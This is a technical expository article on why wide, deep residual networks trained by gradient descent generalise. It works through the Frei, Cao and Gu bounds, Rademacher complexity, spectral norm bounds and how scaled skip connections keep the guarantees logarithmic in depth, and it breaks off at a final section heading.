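# Why wide, deep residual networks trained by gradient descent generalise, and how the guarantees depend on depth

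## The puzzle and the network under study

A residual network is a neural network whose middle layers each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying images, where it made networks of more than a hundred layers practical to train. Like most modern neural networks, residual networks often have far more weights (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. Such overparameterised networks often predict well on new data, even though they should predict badly by the older rules of statistics.

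*Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2019) proves a theorem that explains part of this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The theorem shows that gradient descent, starting from random weights, reaches a residual network that classifies new data accurately, as long as the network is wide enough and the data meet a separation condition. Width is the number of units in each layer and depth is the number of layers. The width the proof needs grows only with the logarithm of the depth.

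### Training error, test error and random labels

Suppose a network learns to classify photographs from n labelled examples. Its training error is the fraction of those examples that it classifies wrongly. Its test error is the fraction it classifies wrongly among new examples from the same source or, in theoretical work, the probability that it misclassifies one such example. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so a network with 2% training error and 10% test error has a gap of eight percentage points. A small gap doesn't by itself make a network accurate. A classifier that chooses between two classes by tossing a coin is wrong about half the time on both old and new data, so it has almost no gap. A guarantee about new data must therefore bound both the training error and the gap.

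The traditional way to bound the gap is to measure how flexible the whole family of models is, and the crudest such measure is the number of parameters. A model with few parameters that fits many examples has probably caught a real pattern, because it had little room to fit an accidental one. This reasoning fails when there are more parameters than examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. It projects the inputs onto one direction, so that each becomes a single number, sorts these numbers, and gives each unit a threshold just below one of them. The first unit is then active for every example, the second for all but the first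 example, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights one at a time, each correcting its own example without disturbing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, about 102,000 weights would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find such weights in a practical network. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

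| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

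Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Only the labels changed between the Inception network's two runs, yet the gap between its training and test accuracy rose from 14 points to 90. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of weights or the choice of optimiser must be the same for both runs, so it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels. A larger Inception network also matched 95.20% of random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain the high test accuracy on true labels either. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small one compared with the effect of changing the labels.

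Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. As the corrupted share grew, training error stayed at zero while test error climbed steadily towards 90%, so the networks learned whatever signal remained and memorised the rest. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) classifies overfitting by how well a model predicts after fitting its training data perfectly. Overfitting is benign if predictions are still correct almost everywhere, tempered if the perfect fit clearly reduces accuracy, and catastrophic if predictions fail everywhere. The overfitting in the partly corrupted runs looks tempered.

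Researchers disagree about how deep the puzzle goes. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it never called for new theory. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10. A polynomial of order 150 shows the same behaviour on a small problem if its fitting procedure penalises high-order terms more than low-order ones. It can fit pure noise, but it fits a simple curve to structured data. Wilson prefers to explain generalisation with PAC-Bayes and related bounds. The simplest of these gives every possible function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, and the gap is then at most of order √(log(1/P(h))/n). This bound depends on the prior probability of the function that training selects, not on the size of the family of functions. Such bounds can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites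 one that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%.

Wilson is surely right that parameter counts are a poor proxy for complexity. But a bound of this kind is calculated after training, from how far the finished network can be compressed, and he leaves open why larger networks end up more compressible. Frei and colleagues aim to show, before any training, that gradient descent will find a network that generalises. They use a different tool, which Wilson thinks cannot explain overparameterised networks, and avoid his objection by applying it to a much smaller family of networks.

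### Rademacher complexity

The tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs to get signs ξ_1, …, ξ_n, each +1 or −1. Score a function f by the average of ξ_i f(x_i), which for a function with outputs ±1 is 1 when it matches every sign and about 0 when it does no better than chance. Take the best score in the family F, then average over all coin tosses:

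R(F) = E_ξ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ ξ_i f(x_i) ]

A family with a single function has complexity zero, because each coin is as likely to agree with it as to disagree. A family of two functions, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, has complexity 1/2 when n = 2. Half the time the two coins agree, and one of the functions matches both and scores 1. The other half of the time the coins differ and both functions score 0. The complexity falls to about 0.08 with 100 inputs and about 0.004 with 50,000, because the proportion of heads in a long run of tosses is usually close to half. A family that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1 however large n is.

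The link to the generalisation gap is a standard theorem. Take any measure of error that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the function's output does. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the family satisfies

average error on new data ≤ average error on the training data + 2R(F) + C √(log(1/δ)/n)

with C a fixed constant. The theorem holds for all members of F at once, so it covers whichever one training selects. The price is that a few badly behaved members spoil the bound for all. Since the networks of Zhang and colleagues fit random labels, the family of all such networks has complexity close to 1, and the theorem then limits the gap to about 2, when no gap can exceed 1 anyway. Anyone who wants a useful result from it has to shrink the family.

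### Bounds built from the size of the weights

One way to shrink it is to admit only networks whose weights are small in some sense. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known result of this type. The spectral norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never stretch differences, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how far the output of a plain network can move when the input moves by one unit. (A plain network is one without the additive design.) For ReLU networks with L weight matrices A_1, …, A_L the complexity measure is

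(Π ‖A_i‖) × ( Σ ( ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1} / ‖A_i‖ )^{2/3} )^{3/2}

Here M_i is a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the starting weights, and the (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns. For inputs of length one, the gap is at most of order this quantity divided by √n and by the output margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. Dividing by the margin makes sense only because the bound also includes the norms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound without such normalisation is invalid, because rescaling the weights can enlarge the margins.

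Depth and width appear explicitly in this formula only in logarithms, but they also affect the norms. A large square matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 2/m, the usual random start for m units, has a spectral norm near 2.8, and twenty such factors multiply to about a billion. Even if every spectral norm were exactly 1 and every layer had moved equally far from its reference matrix, the second bracket would still grow like L^{3/2}. Width increases the bound through the (2,1) norm. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, calculated that when each weight matrix stays within a distance τ of its random start, the formula gives a gap of order mτ/√n for a network of fixed depth. Their own analysis of the same networks gives τ√(m/n) when τ is small enough, which is a hundred times smaller at a width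 of 10,000.

A better proof cannot remove the product of norms for the same family of networks. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most a given value have a Rademacher complexity at least proportional to that value. Bounds that use other norms can be worse. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, examine an earlier bound that multiplies Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). If every matrix has rank r and spectral norm 1, and stretches r independent directions equally, this bound requires on the order of r^L examples for L layers, or about ten billion for ten layers of rank ten. Ledent and colleagues judge even the spectral bounds "largely vacuous by large margins".

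The spectral approach captures differences that parameter counting misses. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap, and the normalised margins were visibly worse for random labels. The spectral bound is therefore a useful indicator of difficulty, but its numerical value is far too large to guarantee anything.

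For residual networks, the bound need not grow with depth either. In *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, Huang, Sun and Wu (2026) multiply each layer's correction by T/L for a fixed number T and obtain a bound whose leading term does not depend on the number of layers. The bound holds for every network whose weights stay below a given size, whatever method produced them. This weakens one argument for studying the training procedure, that bounds which ignore it must get worse with depth. The other argument still holds, because a bound on the generalisation gap alone does not show whether gradient descent can reach a network in the family that fits the data.

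### Why layers that add a correction

That last question led to residual networks. In principle, extra layers can never make the best achievable training error worse, because a deeper network can copy the shallower one and have each added layer pass its input through unchanged. But He and colleagues found that training did not achieve this. On CIFAR-10, a plain convolutional network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. On ImageNet, the error on held-out images rose from 27.94% with 18 layers to 28.54% with 34, and the deeper network again had the higher training error, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Vanishing gradients, the usual explanation, also seemed unlikely, because the networks used batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's signals during training) and the gradients had healthy sizes. Tripling the number of training steps did not fix the problem.

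To fix this, they had a group of layers compute a correction F(x) and output x + F(x). The skip connection carries x forward unchanged, and the residual branch is the trainable part F. When F is zero, the group passes its input through without having to learn to copy it. With skip connections, the ImageNet error was 27.88% at 18 layers and 25.03% at 34, with the same number of weights as the plain networks. At 110 layers on CIFAR-10, the plain network's error stayed above 60%, while the residual network reached a test error of 6.43%.

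This is mainly evidence about training error. The same experiments are less encouraging about the generalisation gap at extreme depth. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% without difficulty, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than that of the 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million weights. They also found that the branches had smaller outputs in deeper networks, so each layer changed the signal less. Frei and colleagues build a similar property into their model.

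### The model of Frei, Cao and Gu

The network takes an input x of d numbers, scaled to length one, and sorts it into one of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Write σ for the ReLU function applied to each entry of a vector. The layers are

x_1 = σ(W_1ᵀx)

x_l = x_{l−1} + θ σ(W_lᵀx_{l−1}), for l = 2, …, L

x_{L+1} = σ(W_{L+1}ᵀx_L)

and the output is f_W(x) = vᵀx_{L+1}. A positive output means class +1 and a negative one class −1.

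The first layer turns the d input numbers into m hidden ones. Each middle layer adds a residual branch, multiplied by the residual scaling factor θ, to its input. The theorems require θ to be at most a constant divided by L, so doubling the number of layers halves this limit. The last hidden layer has no skip connection, and its width may differ from m by a constant factor. The vector v has one entry for each unit of that layer, half of them +1 and half −1. Frei and colleagues keep v fixed during training for simplicity and note that their method extends to a trainable v.

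If all layers have width m, the matrices W_1, …, W_{L+1} contain dm + Lm² weights. For full-size CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, such a network with 20 layers of 1,000 units would have about 23 million weights, or about 460 per training image.

Each entry of each matrix is initially drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 2/m. The factor of 2 makes up for the ReLU, which on average halves a signal's squared length, so the first layer's output starts with a length close to one. Half of the fixed signs are negative, so the contributions of the last layer's units largely cancel at initialisation, which keeps the outputs moderate however wide the network is.

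Training minimises the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. For one example the loss is ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) with z = y f_W(x), which is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. The training loss L_S(W) is the average over all n examples. Every step uses the whole training set (full-batch gradient descent) and updates every matrix with the same step size η:

W_l ← W_l − η ∇_{W_l} L_S(W)

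This network is much simpler than those of He and colleagues, which are convolutional, with two or three weight layers in every branch, a further ReLU after most additions, and batch normalisation throughout. He and colleagues also trained on small random batches of examples, with momentum and weight decay. The theorem covers none of these features, so its result comes from the additive structure, the small θ, the width and the random start.

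### The surrogate error

The fraction of wrong answers is awkward to analyse because it jumps whenever an output changes sign. Cao and Gu therefore replaced it with a smooth quantity, the surrogate error, and Frei and colleagues took it over. On the training set it is

E_S(W) = (1/n) Σ 1/(1 + exp(y_i f_W(x_i)))

and E_D(W) is the same average over the whole distribution from which the data come. An example with y f = 3 contributes about 0.05 and one with y f = −3 about 0.95. Twice the surrogate error is at least the classification error, for this reason:

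If y f_W(x) < 0, then exp(y f_W(x)) < 1, so 2/(1 + exp(y f_W(x))) > 1; otherwise this quantity is still positive.

It is therefore never below the 0-or-1 count of mistakes, and averaging gives P(y f_W(x) < 0) ≤ 2E_D(W).

(In their appendix Frei and colleagues print exp(−z) where the argument needs exp(z); Cao and Gu have the correct form.)

The surrogate error is also useful because it is related to the size of the gradient. Each term 1/(1 + exp(z)) is exactly −ℓ′(z), the rate at which the loss falls as z rises, so the gradient of the training loss is an average of the gradients of f_W, weighted by each example's surrogate term. A large surrogate error therefore means a large gradient, unless the examples' contributions cancel. For the surrogate error to give a small bound on the classification error, training has to make the outputs confident as well as correct. A network that classifies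 every example correctly but only with y f = 0.1 has a surrogate error of about 0.475, and doubling that gives a useless bound of 95%.

### Small enough to generalise, large enough to fit

Frei and colleagues shrink the family to the neighbourhood of radius τ, which contains all networks whose every weight matrix lies within Frobenius distance τ of its initial value. This region is narrow because a starting matrix of width 10,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 141 and τ is at most 1, so each middle layer changes by less than one per cent of its initial norm. A bound for such a family is algorithm-dependent, because it covers only the networks that gradient descent can reach.

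Write R_τ for the Rademacher complexity of the neighbourhood. The surrogate error lies between 0 and 1 and changes more slowly than the network's output, so the theorem on Rademacher complexity applies to it. Doubling everything gives, for every network in the neighbourhood,

P(y f_W(x) < 0) ≤ 2E_D(W) ≤ 2E_S(W) + 4R_τ + C √(log(1/δ)/n)

with a new constant C. The terms on the right pull τ in opposite directions. A small τ keeps R_τ low, since networks that barely differ from their common starting point cannot match many patterns of random signs. But the neighbourhood must also contain a network with small surrogate error on the training set, and gradient descent must get there before it leaves. The proof has to find a radius at which both hold.

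The network cannot fit arbitrary labels inside so small a region. As Cao and Gu observe, if the labels are coin tosses independent of the inputs, no classifier can have an expected error below one half, however many examples it trains on. The theory therefore needs an assumption about the data, and Frei and colleagues assume that a reference function of a certain type separates the two classes with a margin γ on all possible data. Random labels violate this assumption. The bound on R_τ still holds for them because it does not depend on the labels, but a small E_S within the neighbourhood is no longer guaranteed, so the theory can treat the two runs of Zhang and colleagues differently even though the network is the same.

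Depth makes both requirements harder to meet. A change in an early weight matrix passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output. If every layer amplifies it, a small τ no longer guarantees a small change in the function, and the neighbourhood may contain very different networks. The effect of a single gradient step also becomes hard to predict. The amount of amplification in this model depends on the skip connections and on θ.

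## How scaled skip connections keep signals and gradients bounded at any depth

Written as a product of matrices, the network shows where amplification can occur. For a given input x, each ReLU unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Let Σ_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This record of on and off units is the layer's activation pattern. Then σ(W_lᵀx_{l−1}) = Σ_l W_lᵀx_{l−1}, and a middle layer becomes

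x_l = (I + θΣ_l W_lᵀ) x_{l−1}

The identity matrix I is the skip connection and the other term is the residual branch. On its way through layers a to b, the signal meets the product

H_a^b = (I + θΣ_b W_bᵀ) ⋯ (I + θΣ_a W_aᵀ)

Frei and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of this product stays below a constant at any depth if θ is of order 1/L. Most of their theorem's claims about depth follow from this bound.

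### The norm of the product

The proof starts with the size of a single random matrix. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, gives the standard inequality. An N × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries has a spectral norm of at most √N + √n + t, except with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). The middle layers' matrices have m rows and m columns, and their entries are √(2/m) times as large as standard ones. Their norms are therefore at most

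√(2/m) (2√m + t) = 2√2 + t√(2/m)

The first term is about 2.83, and the second goes to zero as the width grows. The first layer's matrix has d rows instead of m, so the same bound holds for its norm as long as m is at least d.

Now let C be a number that none of the norms ‖W_l‖ exceeds. The identity has norm 1, and Σ_l has norm at most 1 because it only deletes coordinates. By the triangle inequality,

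‖I + θΣ_l W_lᵀ‖ ≤ 1 + θ‖Σ_l‖‖W_l‖ ≤ 1 + Cθ

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, there are fewer than L middle layers, and 1 + u never exceeds e^u. Hence

‖H_a^b‖ ≤ (1 + Cθ)^L ≤ exp(CθL)

This works like compound interest. Each layer can enlarge a signal by a fraction Cθ at most, and when θ = c/L the total over L layers is at most exp(Cc), which does not contain L. Putting C = 2√2 into (1 + Cθ)^L gives these values:

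| Depth L | Scaling factor θ | Bound on the norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/100 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 0.000035 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 × 10^58 |

Frei and colleagues take θ small enough to make the bound 1.01. By the formula above, this requires θ to be about 0.0035/L, which is much smaller than 1/L. A constant of 17 would also work for the bounds in this section, but it would make the constants later in the proof worse.

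The argument holds for any diagonal matrices Σ_l of norm at most 1, so once the random weight matrices have norm at most 2.83, the bound covers every input and every activation pattern. The argument also applies during training, as long as the weights stay within distance τ ≤ 1 of their initial values. Each weight matrix then has norm at most 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, and with θ = 1/L the bound rises from 16.9 to about 46. Without the skip connections, each factor would be Σ_l W_lᵀ alone and the same argument would give 2.83^L, which is exponential in depth, so proofs for plain networks have to track individual vectors through the layers.

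### How much signals grow in practice

The bound describes the worst direction in every layer, so a real signal might grow far less. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) gives the exact distribution of a random ReLU layer's output. For a fixed vector h, each coordinate of σ(Wᵀh) is zero with probability one half, and otherwise it is the absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable with variance 2‖h‖²/m. The output's squared length therefore averages ‖h‖², with a standard deviation of √(5/m)‖h‖², which is about 2% of the average at a width of m = 10,000.

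Skip connections alone are not enough to control the signal. If θ = 1, each branch adds a vector that is on average as long as the signal. Both vectors have only non-negative coordinates, so they cannot cancel, and the average squared length at least doubles in every middle layer. After 99 such layers the typical length is at least 8 × 10^14, which is far below 10^58 but still too large to be usable. *Stable ResNet* (2020) shows that gradients also explode at initialisation in deep residual networks with unscaled branches.

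With θ of order 1/L the growth is mild, and for a very wide network one can calculate it. Two numbers suffice: the signal's length r, and the sum s of its coordinates divided by √m. From the mean of a Gaussian's positive part, each branch adds θr/√π to s and, to leading order, θs/√π to r. The signal starts with r = 1 and s = 1/√π, and solving for r at the end of the middle layers gives

r ≈ cosh(θL/√π) + (1/√π) sinh(θL/√π)

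At θ = 1/L this equals 1.50, compared with the worst-case bound of 16.9.

The same formula limits how much larger θ could be in this model. At θ = 1/√L the length would grow roughly like exp(0.56√L), passing 100 at a depth of 100 and 10^24 at a depth of 10,000. *Stabilize Deep ResNet with A Sharp Scaling Factor τ* (2019) proves that scaling of order 1/√L is enough for a residual network whose random terms average to zero. Here they don't, because every branch ends in a ReLU and its output is never negative. The network of Frei and colleagues therefore needs the limit of order 1/L, which is not just a result of the triangle inequality being loose.

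### Why signals cannot fade

The proof also requires that signals not become too small. A unit whose input is nearly zero can switch on or off after a tiny change in the weights, and many such switches would make the network's behaviour hard to predict.

The branches' non-negative outputs, which cause the growth at large θ, also keep the signal from shrinking. All coordinates of x_1 are non-negative because they come out of a ReLU, and each middle layer adds θσ(W_lᵀx_{l−1}), which is non-negative too. No coordinate can therefore decrease, so x_{l,j} ≥ x_{1,j} and ‖x_l‖ ≥ ‖x_1‖ for every middle layer. This holds for any weights, trained or untrained, and any positive θ. Randomness matters only for the first layer, which must produce a signal of reasonable length, and for the last hidden layer, which has no skip connection. The last hidden layer's matrix is independent of x_L at initialisation,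 so the distribution from Allen-Zhu and colleagues applies again and the layer roughly preserves the signal's length.

This argument is simple because of the choice of model. In the image networks of He and colleagues, a residual branch ends in a weight layer followed by batch normalisation, so it can add negative numbers and shrink a coordinate. A proof for those networks would need another way to show that signals don't fade.

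### Nearby inputs stay nearby

A bound on the size of signals does not yet limit how differently the network treats two similar inputs x and x′, because their activation patterns may differ. A small identity about the ReLU solves this. For any two numbers u and y,

σ(u) − σ(y) = D (u − y), with D between 0 and 1

For example, u = 3 and y = −1 give outputs 3 and 0, and the difference of 3 is 0.75 times the original difference of 4. Applied to every unit of a layer, the identity gives a diagonal matrix D_l of norm at most 1, and

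x_l − x′_l = (I + θD_l W_lᵀ)(x_{l−1} − x′_{l−1})

This has the same form as before, with D_l in place of Σ_l, so the same bound on the product applies. The first and last hidden layers contribute additional factors of ‖W_1‖ and ‖W_{L+1}‖. At L = 100 and θ = 1/100, the distance between two inputs can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2.83 × 16.3 × 2.83, or about 130, by the last hidden layer. Frei and colleagues' smaller θ reduces this to about 8. With either θ, the map from the input to each hidden layer is Lipschitz continuous with a constant independent of L.

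(For the first layer, Frei and colleagues print the difference of the two activation patterns as the diagonal matrix. That would imply that two inputs with the same pattern always give the same output. With D in its place the step is correct, and the bound is unchanged.)

### From one input to all inputs, and from one layer to L layers

The statements so far about random matrices hold with high probability for a single matrix or a single input, but the theorem requires them to hold for all layers and inputs at once.

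For the layers, a union bound is enough: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Each of the L + 1 matrices exceeds its limit with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2), so the chance that any of them does is at most 2(L + 1)exp(−t²/2). To make this equal to an allowed failure probability δ, set t = √(2 log(2(L + 1)/δ)). The norms can then exceed 2.83 by at most

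t√(2/m) = 2√(log(2(L + 1)/δ)/m)

The width must therefore be at least a multiple of log(L/δ), which is where the logarithm of the depth enters. With δ = 1%, a width of about 4,000 is enough to keep the excess below 0.1 for 100 layers, and about 5,800 is enough for 10,000 layers. More layers give more chances for an unusually large matrix, but the probability of one falls exponentially with the width, so a little extra width makes up for many extra layers.

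There are infinitely many inputs of length 1, so a union bound over all of them is impossible. The standard remedy is a net, a finite set of inputs such that every input is within a small distance ε of one of them. Vershynin's notes show by comparing volumes that a net of at most (1 + 2/ε)^d points exists. The net is a largest possible set of points on the sphere with every two at least ε apart. Every other input is closer than ε to some point in the set, or it could be added. Balls of radius ε/2 around the points do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2, so the number of points is at most the large ball's volume divided by a small ball's volume, which is (1 + 2/ε)^d.

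Frei and colleagues use ε = 1/m. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, and a width m of one million, the number of points in the net may have more than 19,000 digits, but the union bound depends only on its natural logarithm, which is about 45,000. Once the signal lengths are within bounds at every net point, Lipschitz continuity extends the result to all other inputs. If x̂ is the nearest net point to x, then x_l differs from x̂_l by at most a constant divided by m. In their proof, the upper limit on signal length rises from 1.02 at the net points to 1.024 on the whole sphere.

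The resulting condition on the width is

m ≥ C_0 d log(mL/δ)

with a constant C_0 whose value they do not give. The width appears on both sides, which is harmless because m grows much faster than log m. If C_0 were 1, then for CIFAR-10 images and δ = 1% the condition would require a width of about 62,000 at 100 layers and 77,000 at 10,000 layers. Making the network a hundred times deeper would thus cost about a quarter more width, but even the starting figure is far wider than practical layers, mainly because of the factor d.

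The condition is also somewhat stronger than necessary in its dependence on depth. Only the first and last hidden layers need the net, because the bound on the middle layers covers all inputs. Treating the two groups of layers separately gives a requirement of order d log(m/δ) + log(L/δ), in which d does not multiply log L. Combining the two terms shortens the statement, and the dependence on depth remains logarithmic.

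### The gradient and its factor θ

The same product determines the gradient. For any layer l, the output of the network is

f_W(x) = vᵀ H_{l+1}^{L+1} x_l

Here H_{l+1}^{L+1} collects all maps after layer l, including the last hidden layer's Σ_{L+1}W_{L+1}ᵀ, and is the identity when l = L + 1. Now change the matrix of one middle layer from W_l to W_l + Δ, with Δ so small that no unit switches on or off. The signal x_{l−1} stays the same, because it comes from earlier layers. The branch output changes by Σ_l Δᵀx_{l−1}, and the layer adds θ times this change to its output. The later layers then carry it to the end:

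change in f_W(x) = θ vᵀ H_{l+1}^{L+1} Σ_l Δᵀ x_{l−1}

The gradient is the matrix whose entries multiply the corresponding entries of Δ in this expression. For the middle layers, 2 ≤ l ≤ L, it is

∇_{W_l} f_W(x) = θ x_{l−1} vᵀ H_{l+1}^{L+1} Σ_l

The first and last hidden layers have the same formula without θ, since nothing scales their outputs. (At an input where some unit sits exactly at its switching point, the formula uses the convention that the unit is off.)

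This matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its Frobenius norm is the product of their lengths. The column is the incoming signal x_{l−1}, whose length is at most a constant. The row is v, sent backwards through the later layers. Since v has about m entries of ±1, its length is about √m, and the bound on the product of the later layers means they increase that length by at most a constant factor. The gradient norm is therefore at most a constant times √m for the first and last hidden layers, and at most a constant times θ√m for each middle layer.

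Since the training loss's gradient averages these gradients with the surrogate terms as weights, Frei and colleagues conclude that, throughout the neighbourhood,

‖∇_{W_l} L_S(W)‖_F ≤ C √m E_S(W) for the first and last hidden layers

‖∇_{W_l} L_S(W)‖_F ≤ θ C √m E_S(W) for each middle layer

The factor θ keeps the middle layers' contributions from accumulating with depth. The bounds on the gradient norms of the L − 1 middle layers add up to (L − 1)θC√m E_S(W). If θ is at most 1/L, this sum is less than the bound for the first layer.

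A gradient step on a middle layer changes the network's output in proportion to θ², because the step changes the layer's matrix in proportion to θ and the forward pass multiplies the effect of that change by θ again. At L = 100 and θ = 1/100, this factor is 1/10,000 for each middle layer. If every layer's gradient were the same fraction of its limit, the updates to all 99 middle layers together would change the output about 1% as much as the update to the first layer.

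## Why the network is almost linear in its weights near initialisation

Training steps switch some units on or off, because a wide layer has thousands of pre-activations (the numbers that enter the ReLU functions) and some of them always lie close to zero. The gradient formula assumes that the weights change too little for this to happen, so the proof must limit how much the switches matter. Within distance τ of the initial weights, the network's output differs from a linear function of the weights by at most a constant times τ^(4/3)√(m log m), at any depth.

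The idea predates this proof. According to Frei and colleagues, Li and Liang (2018) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and found that the activation pattern for a given example changes little during training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues then proved an inequality for deep networks that bounds the effect of the changes that do occur.

### A single unit

Suppose a change in the weights moves a unit's pre-activation from z to z + u. If z and z + u have the same sign, the output changes by u if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off, exactly as the gradient predicts. If the signs differ, the prediction is wrong by |z + u|. For example, with z = 0.3 and u = −0.5, the gradient predicts an output of −0.2, but the unit outputs 0.

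A unit whose pre-activation starts at z and changes by u can cross zero only if |u| is larger than |z|, so only units that start near zero switch. The linearisation error of a unit that switches is |u| − |z|, which is never larger than |u|.

Layers also cause a non-linearity separate from the switches, because their weights multiply. Two units in a chain, each with weight 1, turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. If both weights rise to 1.01, the output is 1.0201, while the linear approximation gives 1.02. The difference of 0.0001 is the product of the two weight changes.

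### How far the signals move

Now compare two whole networks in the neighbourhood, with weights W and W′, on the same input. Write x_l and x′_l for their signals after layer l. A unit's pre-activation can differ between them because its own weights differ or because earlier layers send it a different signal. The identity for differences of ReLU outputs separates these two causes in every middle layer:

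x′_l − x_l = (I + θD_l W_lᵀ)(x′_{l−1} − x_{l−1}) + θD_l (W′_l − W_l)ᵀ x′_{l−1}

Here D_l is again a diagonal matrix of norm at most 1. The layer enlarges the difference it receives by a factor of at most 1 + Cθ, and adds a new difference of at most a constant times θ‖W′_l − W_l‖. Over L layers the enlargements multiply to a constant, so at every layer the signals differ by at most a constant times

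h(W′, W) = ‖W′_1 − W_1‖ + θ(‖W′_2 − W_2‖ + … + ‖W′_L − W_L‖) + ‖W′_{L+1} − W_{L+1}‖

(Frei and colleagues print squared norms in their statement of this bound, but their proof gives the first powers used here.)

This weighted distance, h, removes the depth from the rest of the argument. If each of the L + 1 matrices moves by τ, the plain sum of the distances is (L + 1)τ, which is 101τ for 100 layers. In h, each middle layer is weighted by θ, so together they add less than θLτ. When θ is at most 1/L, h is at most 3τ at any depth.

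The bound holds whichever units switch, because D_l always has norm at most 1. Plain networks are harder to treat because the bounds on the signals and the switches depend on each other, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to bound both together, layer by layer.

### How many units switch

At initialisation, if the incoming signal has length one, a layer's pre-activations are independent Gaussian variables with variance 2/m. Their typical size is √(2/m), or about 0.014 when the width m is 10,000. The probability that a given pre-activation lies within β of zero is at most β√(m/π), so on average at most 0.56 m^(3/2)β of the layer's units have pre-activations that close to zero.

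Let the weights now move by up to τ in each layer. The changes in one layer's pre-activations form a vector of length at most Cτ, because both the layer's weights and its incoming signal have moved by at most order τ. A unit that starts further than β from zero can switch only if its pre-activation changes by more than β. If k such units switch, the squared length of the vector is more than kβ², so k is less than C²τ²/β². Counting every unit within β of zero as switched, to be safe, gives

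number of switched units ≤ C m^(3/2)β + C τ²/β²

with a new constant C. The proof is free to choose β. A large β counts too many units as close to zero, and a small β allows too many of the others to switch. The two terms balance at β = m^(−1/2)τ^(2/3), where both are of order mτ^(2/3). With m = 10,000, τ = 0.001 and the constants set to 1, about 100 units switch for a given input, or 1% of the layer.

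For the worst possible change, this count is close to exact. Suppose we push the units nearest to zero just past it, until the vector of changes has length τ. For small τ this switches about 0.98 mτ^(2/3) units, or 98 in the example. Spreading the same total change evenly over the layer switches only about three. The trained weights depend on the random initial ones, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that nobody can control this dependence, so their bounds have to cover every possible change of the given size, including the worst.

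The count must also hold for all inputs at once, and for this Frei and colleagues again use a net. Their version of the count needs a width of at least a constant times β^(−1)√(d log(1/(βδ))). Putting in the chosen β and solving for m gives

m ≥ C τ^(−4/3) d log(m/(τδ))

This condition doesn't depend explicitly on depth, but it requires very wide layers when τ is small. For CIFAR-10 images, with τ = 0.001, δ = 1% and C = 1, it requires about a billion units per layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues count the units near zero with a Chernoff bound, which is much stronger for rare events than the inequality Frei and colleagues use. Using the Chernoff bound in Frei and colleagues' argument would replace τ^(−4/3) with τ^(−2/3) and add a separate term in log(L/δ). The requirement in the example would then fall to less than ten million units per layer.

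### What the switched units do to the output

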